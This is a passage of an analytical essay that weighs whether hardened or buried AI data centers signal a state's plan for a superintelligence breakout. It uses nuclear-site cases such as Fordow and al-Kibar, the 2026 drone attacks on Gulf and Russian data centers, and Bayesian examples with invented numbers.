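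Most of these clues could have shared a cause, because any large underground project of the North Korean army would probably have had soldiers, electricity, engineers and a remote location, whatever the tunnels were for. The dam was a somewhat better clue because a reactor needs cooling water, but other users need water too. Together, the clues were good evidence of a military project and much weaker evidence of a reactor.

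North Korea's explanations were signals, and they conflicted. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, its officials first insisted that the site was for storing food. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reports that they connected it with national security but denied that it was nuclear. North Korea asked for $300 million to let the Americans in and later accepted food aid instead.

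Fourteen Americans visited Kumchang-ni in May 1999. The State Department's *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni* (1999) says that they spent days underground, chose their own route and measured every tunnel in the main complex. They found almost nothing but bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or that their hosts were hiding part of the site.

The absence of equipment offered limited reassurance, because an unfinished reactor site could have been just as empty. A few days after the visit, the State Department told reporters that construction had not yet reached the stage when any plant equipment would be expected there.

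The size and layout of the tunnels were better evidence. American experts concluded from them that the site was unsuitable for a reactor of the type at Yongbyon and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. They added that the site was large enough that North Korea could still use it for reprocessing after substantial modifications. A second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty in May 2000, according to the State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000).

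The inspectors thus learned what was there, and any suspicion that North Korea was building a reactor at the site in 1999 was wrong. The published findings don't include the tunnels' purpose, and critics objected that North Korea could convert them later.

### Fordow, the buried plant

Iran's plant at Fordow, near Qom, was protected against both strikes and theft, since it was underground and heavily guarded. American, British and French intelligence services had been watching its construction for years when Iran disclosed it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, in a letter dated September 21, 2009.

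Four days later, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials explained how they had interpreted the site. Iran already had a much larger plant at Natanz for enriching uranium, but inspectors visited it regularly and would have noticed an attempt to make material for weapons. The Americans therefore expected Iran to build another plant in secret. They had information that Fordow would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which they said was too few for a commercial plant but the right number to make material for a bomb or two a year.

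The officials had kept quiet for years partly because a site like Fordow could have several uses at an early stage of construction. They said their intelligence had pointed to a centrifuge plant from the beginning, but they wanted to wait until the building itself supported the claim. An underground site's protection can be visible years before its contents are. A photograph of the excavation for a buried data center would likewise show the protection but not the contents.

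Inspectors visited Fordow on October 26 and 27 and confirmed that Iran was building it to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Pipes, tanks and mounting pads were in place, but the centrifuges had not arrived. The intelligence services had been right about the kind of plant and its size.

Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it had put the plant there because the threat of military attack had grown, Natanz was among the targets, and it wanted a backup plant so that an attack could not stop enrichment. By this account, the protection was what it looked like, strike protection for work that Iran wanted to continue.

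Burying the enrichment plant may be strong evidence of strike protection, but it didn't establish what the enriched uranium was for. A state secretly preparing to make weapons would bury the plant, and so would a state that feared an attack on a civilian program, so the likelihood ratio between these explanations is not far from 1. The small number of centrifuges was evidence against a commercial plant, but weaker evidence against a backup or pilot plant, which is what Iran called it.

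The secrecy and the dates were more useful. Iran said its nuclear agency had received the site in the second half of 2007 and started building the enrichment plant then. Commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran could explain the earlier work, since it said the site was one of several protected centers it had already prepared for various organizations. But other governments told the IAEA that design of the plant had begun in 2006. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligation to report the plant even if Iran's dates were right.

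After two days inside the plant, the inspectors still had questions about its purpose. They asked to interview its designers and see the original drawings, because a finished room doesn't show what its builders first intended.

### Al-Kibar, the disguised reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Seven months later, American officials explained in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) how they had concluded that it was a nuclear reactor.

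Since at least 2001, intelligence analysts had had information about contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, and in 2005 they received indications of a joint project in one part of Syria. They searched satellite images of the region only after that, and found a big building they couldn't identify. Without the earlier intelligence, it would have been one of many large buildings in the desert, almost none of which are reactors.

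Syria's reactor didn't look like one from above. Officials saw no massive electrical supply, no large ventilation system and, most importantly, no cooling system. Syria had added thin outer walls and a light false roof to the building, which hid an outline like that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Pipes were to carry cooling water from the river to an underground tank. The apparent absence of these features was therefore weak evidence that the building wasn't a reactor, since a state concealing a reactor would try to hide them.

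In spring 2007, the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken from the ground, some of them inside during construction. They showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of tubes for control rods and fuel that closely resembled Yongbyon's. Because the photographs came from one collection, anyone who could forge one could forge the rest, so they could not be counted as independent pieces of evidence. The analysts therefore compared them with satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched.

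They also considered other explanations. The building had no power lines for sending out electricity. It also lacked the fuel storage and turbines of an oil-fired power plant, and the pipes that would carry water from a waterworks to fields or a treatment plant. Each absence counted as evidence because nobody would have had a reason to hide these features, unlike the cooling equipment.

The officials stated their confidence in each conclusion separately. At the time of the strike, they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They believed Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. But they had low confidence in that judgment because they had found no reprocessing plant in the area and no other parts of a weapons program.

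Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said that the site was an unfinished military position. In an interview quoted by AP (2008), he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without protection and "not guarded by anti-aircraft guns." He was treating the lack of air defenses as evidence of an innocent purpose, which would have been a good argument if Syria had been building the reactor openly. But air defenses around an isolated building in the desert would have drawn attention to it, so a secret reactor might well have had none. The reactor relied on secrecy for protection against a strike, and it lost that protection once someone brought out the photographs.

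Syria blew up the ruins that October and covered them with earth. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, according to The Jerusalem Post, but it couldn't settle the matter while Assad was in power. After his fall in late 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and they excavated the site in August 2026.

The IAEA's report of September 1, 2026, confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction, according to Al-Monitor (2026). At a connected location, Syria had about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons in fuel rods. That helps answer where the fuel would come from, which the American officials couldn't say publicly in 2008. The report's wording, as quoted in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026), is a little more cautious.

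It is harder to judge whether Syria meant the reactor for weapons. Murphy (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a reactor of this type could quickly produce material usable in nuclear weapons. This makes the American inference more plausible, but it doesn't show what Syria had decided to do with the reactor.

An observer who ranked Syrian buildings by their visible protection would have put the al-Kibar reactor near the bottom. A gigawatt data center would give off too much heat to hide the way al-Kibar did, but many small data centers might be able to.

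### Three cases give no error rate

Observers were wrong at Kumchang-ri and right at Fordow and al-Kibar, but these three cases don't show that observers are right two times out of three. They are here because they became famous, because officials published accounts of them and because they show different problems. They leave out places that analysts dismissed and nobody ever visited, and some of those dismissals may have been mistakes.

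Three cases would be too few even if drawn at random, because a method that is wrong half the time would still get all three right one time in eight. It is also unclear what counts as right. At both Fordow and al-Kibar, outsiders identified the plant correctly, but its purpose stayed in dispute.

Inspectors can recognize a reactor or a centrifuge hall by a few distinctive parts. But a protected data center may use the same chips as an unprotected one, and inspectors can't tell from the chips why the owner thickened the roof.

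To measure an error rate for data centers, analysts would have to write down a probability for each of many sites before anyone checked them, then compare those probabilities with what the checks found. If the probabilities are accurate, about 40 percent of the sites given a 40 percent chance of strike protection should turn out to have it. Analysts would also need measured values for the rates invented for the worked example. If about 5 percent of ordinary sites have heavy cover, estimating that share to within 2 percentage points would take a random sample of about 450 ordinary sites.

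Testing a method would be easiest in open countries, because owners there could later supply drawings of their sites. But those owners are also the least likely to be hiding anything, so a method that worked well on their sites might fail against a state that had disguised its own.

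## What strike protection says about a government's plans

A dispute like the one over Fordow's purpose could arise at an AI data center, even after an inspector had measured the roof. A government might have paid for the roof because it plans a breakout and expects rivals to try to stop it, or because drones hit the last data center it built.

The argument for treating strike protection as a sign of a breakout runs as follows:

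1. A state that plans a breakout expects rivals to attack its AI data centers.
2. It therefore protects them against attack.
3. States without such plans leave theirs unprotected.
4. So strike protection reveals a breakout.

The conclusion follows from the third premise alone. If only states planning a breakout protect their data centers, any state with a protected data center is planning one. The other two premises support the inference that a state with unprotected data centers isn't planning a breakout. The premises can have exceptions, since protection is evidence of a planned breakout as long as it is much more common among states planning one than among other states. Critics can therefore weaken the argument by showing that states planning a breakout often leave their data centers unprotected, or that other states often protect theirs.

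The strongest support for the argument is the cost of strike protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a frontier project would raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars and take money away from chips. A company that only serves customers would gain little from a site that could survive a great power's missiles, because no great power would start a war to interrupt a commercial AI service. A government that pays for such protection presumably expects to give a rival a much stronger reason to attack.

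### Whether a state planning a breakout expects an attack

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that rivals would attack. Countries currently regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. An attacker would also risk escalation, since the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A government that relied on the threat of retaliation to deter attacks might attempt a breakout from ordinary buildings.

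They also argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, an event that everyone recognizes as crossing a line. A state could move toward superintelligence in small steps and come close to a breakout without deciding on one or preparing for the reaction.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military hackers already have the job of preparing attacks on a rival's technology. They expect governments to become more willing to disrupt AI projects as officials grasp what superintelligence could do.

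The events of 2026 support part of this reply. Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centers, and Ukraine did so inside a nuclear-armed country. But both countries were already at war, so these attacks are weak evidence that China or the United States would start a war over an AI project.

A state planning a breakout would probably expect some kind of attack, but it is less clear whether the state would expect missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary," because insiders and hackers, whom a concrete roof would not stop, could do enough damage.

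### Hiding, hurrying and threatening

A state that expects missile strikes could hide its data centers or spread the work among many sites instead of reinforcing buildings with concrete. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed computing may make this easier.

A government could also build on the surface to save time. If an ordinary data center takes two years to build, Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate implies six to ten years for a buried one. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the period up to 2025. A state with a lead of that size would probably lose it long before the cavern was ready. Rivals could watch the excavation and sabotage the construction. If the state later needed ten times as many chips, expanding the cavern would be extremely difficult. The state could keep training on the surface while it dug, but rivals could attack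 the surface sites.

The decisive stage of a breakout might take less time than construction. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could be days or weeks. On either timetable, a state starting with existing buildings might have time to put up nets and bring in air defenses, but probably not to dig a facility into a mountain.

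A government can also try to deter strikes with threats instead of physical protection. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them and keep rivals uncertain about their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules. In a comment under their essay, a reader who defends MAIM calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening." A threat wouldn't appear in satellite images, but the government would have to announce it for it to work.

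These alternatives are a problem for the MAIM proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues call the hardening of massive data centers "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise." If they are right, a competent government planning a breakout would usually choose something else, and heavy protection would be a less reliable sign of its plans. Their stated worry is that rumors of hardening can frighten rivals even if the hardening wouldn't work. That is plausible, because a rival may attack based on what it fears. It is a reason to prevent such rumors, but it doesn't show that a fortified site belongs to a state planning a breakout.

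### Theft protection and a secret lead

A state attempting a breakout may need theft protection more than strike protection. It can't keep a decisive lead if a rival can copy its model, and Wildeford and Delaney judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Stolen weights could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, expects both the United States and China to use extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, leaving each with only glimpses of the other's progress. Vetting, sealed rooms and limits on outgoing data would help a government both keep a lead and hide it.

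The reader who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts this implication. The reader lists both hardened buildings and projects that are harder to spy on or steal from as threats to mutual vulnerability, and says stealing weights is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states.

Strong theft protection is poor evidence of a breakout, because companies have good reason to keep weights from criminals, terrorists and competitors, and outsiders can't see most of the measures. But strong theft protection with little strike protection doesn't show that the owner's intentions are harmless, since the owner may have bought the protection that a breakout needs most.

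### The UAE's redesign

The claim that states without breakout plans leave their data centers unprotected is the easiest part of the argument to test, because attackers hit data centers in the UAE, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia in 2026. The biggest project in those countries is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

Six people familiar with the UAE's AI data center plans told Reuters anonymously in September that the country was revising them because of the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The table shows how many of the six Reuters cited for each change.

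| Reported change | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus | Four |
| Drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | Three |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Two |
| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling | One |

Two sources also said that the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, would probably go ahead on the original site with some added protection against aerial attack. Reuters couldn't determine how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, neither confirmed nor denied the report. It said work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and other standards.

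The sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, so Reuters didn't depend on one organization's account. Some of them may still have got their information from the same Emirati officials. Their statements are good evidence that the UAE is considering these changes and weaker evidence that it will make them.

If the UAE does build them, the sites will have overhead cover, spare cooling, air defenses and wide separation, nearly every feature that points to strike protection. They would indeed be protected against strikes, but because of the threat from Iran. According to the sources, officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts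 American troops and which Iran has targeted.

The UAE is also a poor candidate for a breakout of its own. It gets advanced American chips in return for cutting AI ties with China and investing in data centers in the United States, and its partners on the campus include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The United States would hardly choose a site beside an air base under attack as a safe place to train a decisive model, though a Chinese analyst might suspect it of using the Gulf to protect an American breakout.

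### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Russian forces hit several internet providers and data centers in Kyiv in late September 2026, cutting off about 100,000 households, according to Ukrainian officials quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. On October 8, drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The building held tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI models.

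The next day, drones disabled several modules of a Yandex data center in the Kaluga region. A third attack shut down a data center of roughly 40 to 50 megawatts in Vladimir and disrupted more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Yandex then removed its data centers in four regions from its online maps. That may make later attacks slightly harder to plan, but Ukraine had already found three of the buildings.

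By October 18, drones had also struck an unfinished data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one belonging to the social media company VK. The Insider reported a later attack on Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region. Market sources estimated that replacing Yandex's lost equipment would take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026).

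Ukraine's stated reason for these attacks was retaliation, which had nothing to do with superintelligence. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Kaluga strike "our tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Both sides had also attacked refineries, ports and the warehouses of online shops that year. The owner of an AI data center in such a war needs strike protection even if no government objects to its AI.

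Russia is also far from being able to attempt a breakout. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as nowhere near the leading edge of AI and cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that it is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russia can't buy the best chips and has lost many of its engineers. The university's estimate may be biased, but the shortage of chips alone makes a Russian breakout unlikely in the next few years. If Russian owners now protect their data centers, the reason is almost certainly the war.

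### Russia's guidelines

On October 21, the digital ministry announced a task force to protect communications networks, mainly against drones, according to Kommersant. Four days later, the newspaper reported that the ministry had approved recommendations for data centers. The recommendations cover existing, unfinished and planned sites, whoever owns them, and sort the most important into three classes.

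| Class | What would happen if the site failed | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Key state functions could stop for an hour or more | Underground or a bunker |
| K2 | Systems important to a region or an industry could stop for four hours or more | A permanent building above ground |
| K3 | One organization would suffer serious losses, without wide effects on the state | An ordinary building above ground |

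Where a data center is placed also depends on its distance from the border, airfields, energy facilities and major transport hubs, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. Protective structures should shield the cooling and power equipment, as well as the servers, from blast and fragments. For existing data centers, the ministry recommends making them harder to see from the air and adding jamming and other defenses against drones.

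An outsider who later found walled chillers and a buried hall in Russia would therefore be right to classify the site as protected against strikes. But the published classes depend on what else would stop working if the site did. A buried hall might hold tax records, while a company's AI training cluster would belong in K3 and could stay above ground if an interruption would hurt only the company. Burial would be evidence that the state considered a site important, but only weak evidence that the site was for advanced AI.

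Operators are already hanging anti-drone nets, according to The Insider, and ServerNews reports that the telecom company Rostelecom is considering underground data centers with the mining company Nornickel. The governor of the Kemerovo region, in Siberia, has suggested putting data centers in worked-out quarries, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Recommendations and proposals don't prove that anyone will build underground, but the nets show that owners with no prospect of a breakout pay for some protection.

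Some of them acted before the October strikes. In July, VSK, a large Russian insurer, decided that an ordinary Tier III data center was no longer enough and asked for one that could withstand drone attacks, according to CNews. VSK mainly wants to keep its policies and claims online and isn't seeking superintelligence.

### What the numbers do to a suspicion

Wars in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine give many owners a reason for strike protection, but most of the world's AI computing is in the United States and China, where owners have faced no such strikes. The wars therefore weaken the argument much less in those two countries.

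As an example with invented numbers, suppose 5 percent of 1,000 large AI projects belong to a breakout attempt, and 70 percent of those 50 projects have heavy overhead cover. If 10 percent of the other 950 have it too, observers will find cover at 35 breakout projects and 95 others. Finding cover at a project then raises the chance that it is part of a breakout from 5 percent to 27 percent.

If attacks persuade more owners to build cover, and the share of other projects with cover rises to 40 percent, observers will find cover at the same 35 breakout projects and at 380 others. The chance that a covered project is a breakout project then falls to 8 percent, so a roof is hardly evidence of one, even though the roof and the government behind it haven't changed.

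The result also depends on what share of breakout projects have cover. That share might be 30 percent instead of 70 if states planning a breakout prefer secrecy or speed over cover.

| Share of breakout projects with cover | If 10% of other projects have it | If 40% of other projects have it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 8% |
| 30% | 14% | 4% |

In the last case, finding cover lowers the suspicion from 5 percent to 4 percent because cover is more common at ordinary projects than at breakout projects.

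A worldwide average can also mislead. If 40 percent of the other projects have cover overall, half of them could be near a war, where 70 percent have cover, and half in quiet places, where 10 percent do. If, in both settings, 70 percent of breakout projects have cover and the starting suspicion is 5 percent, finding cover leaves the suspicion at 5 percent near a war but raises it to 27 percent in a quiet place. An analyst who used the average would wrongly arrive at 8 percent in both settings.

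A government that would begin sabotage once its suspicion passed 20 percent would attack on the 27 percent figure but not on the 8 percent figure. Arnold warns that a state could attack a harmless project or miss a real breakout and end up dominated. It might make the first mistake if it took a rival's purchase of chips for a national cloud service as a sign of a surge toward superintelligence. The more a government fears missing a breakout, the lower the suspicion on which it will act, and the more damage an exaggerated estimate can do.

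### When hardening follows a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja avoid part of this problem because they would treat hardening as confirmation only after a state had ignored warnings. An Emirati or Russian owner who puts up anti-drone nets has usually received no such warnings about AI, so these cases don't refute their argument.

But under MAIM those warnings can include covert sabotage and cyberattacks. A state attacked in these ways has the same reason to protect itself as the UAE or Yandex, whatever it plans to do with AI. The proper comparison is with other states that have suffered sabotage and have no breakout plans. Many of them would probably harden their sites too, so hardening would be weak evidence of such plans.

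A refusal to negotiate or accept inspections is more informative than strike protection. A state may say it has secrets to protect, but this excuse is less convincing if the rival asks only for a narrow check that the state could safely accept. If a state turned down such a check and then moved its training underground, its rivals would have better reason for suspicion, mostly because of the refusal.

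The MAIM proposal can also weaken the evidence its supporters rely on. Under the proposal, states would make their readiness to sabotage AI projects common knowledge, so that nobody misunderstands an attack. But a government that learns its rivals are ready to attack its data centers has a reason to protect them even if it has no breakout plans.

### The case for protecting data centers as a matter of course

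Some people see protection as ordinary prudence. Daniel Benaim, who worked on Gulf policy at the State Department under President Biden, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure is "vitally necessary" and that every country in the region will look for ways to reduce the risk. Once banks, hospitals and ministries run on the same servers, a government that leaves those servers exposed to reassure a rival puts the public at risk.

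The financial case is also strong. TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026) reports that Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, compared an extra cost of 5 to 10 percent for protective structures, nets, sensors and backup connections with losing 87 percent of a site's value and months of work. If those figures are right, the protection pays for itself when it lowers the chance of such a loss by more than about 6 to 11 percentage points over the life of the site, even without counting the lost work. Few owners in peaceful countries face a risk that high, but many in Russia now may.

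Customers also lose when a data center is attacked. The founder of Pulse, a dating app with 8,000 users, told Reuters that after the attack on Sasovo his company couldn't reach its backup database in Yandex's cloud, and that three years of work were at stake.

A promise between great powers not to fortify their data centers wouldn't have prevented the attacks of 2026. Iran and Ukraine carried out many of them, and neither is a contender for superintelligence, so the promise wouldn't have restrained them. A country that kept it would have left its data centers vulnerable to attack by both.

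The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and putting nets over chillers would hardly be drastic. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no data center above ground can currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, so a great power could still destroy a site that had a net or a thicker roof. States could agree to allow protection against drones but limit deep burial of the largest training sites, which would preserve most of the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

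Such an agreement would be harder to apply to a place like the UAE, where a mountain that protects military data from Iranian missiles would also protect it from many American or Chinese ones. A rival government that cares only about keeping its ability to destroy the site may object to the mountain even if it is sure the UAE has no plans for a breakout.

### What would still discriminate

Protection far beyond the local threat is better evidence of a government's plans than protection alone. Nets and walls around chillers are an ordinary precaution within range of Ukrainian drones. A gigawatt training site under a hundred meters of rock, in the middle of a country with no hostile neighbors, would need more explanation, because only a major power could attack it with weapons that such depth would stop.

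This test can also fail, because officials plan for worse weapons than the enemy has used so far. Bunkers for Russian tax records, for example, may offer more protection than October's drones required. The test is weakest for China and the United States, the two countries where a breakout is most likely. Each has to plan for the other's missiles, so either could describe a very deep bunker as proportionate to the threat.

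An observer can also look at which sites a government protects first. Russia's classes give priority to sites whose failure would interrupt the work of the state. If a government instead buried its training clusters and left its payment systems and military networks in ordinary buildings, the need to keep the country running would not explain the choice, because training can stop and resume later with little harm to the public. The high price of chips could explain shielding them from bombs, but not giving a training site its own buried power and cooling so that it could keep working during an attack.

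The date a country starts protecting its data centers from strikes is also evidence of its government's plans. The UAE began its review after Iranian missile and drone attacks, and Russia wrote its guidelines after the strikes on Yandex. Satellite images could show whether another country started digging before it faced any comparable danger. An early start is only moderate evidence, since some owners are just cautious, as VSK was.

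More direct evidence of a breakout would come from the AI work itself. MAIM's clearest red line is a large fleet of AI systems that develop their successors without human researchers. Arnold adds that new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much as chips and buildings. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American officials and companies in January 2025. They could not have foreseen it from photographs of data center roofs.

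Suppose that information from spies or defectors had raised the estimated probability of a breakout to 30 percent before anyone looked at the roof. With the invented figures for a quiet region, heavy cover would raise it to 75 percent. If 40 percent of ordinary projects had the same cover, the probability would rise only to 43 percent, and most of that would come from the earlier information.
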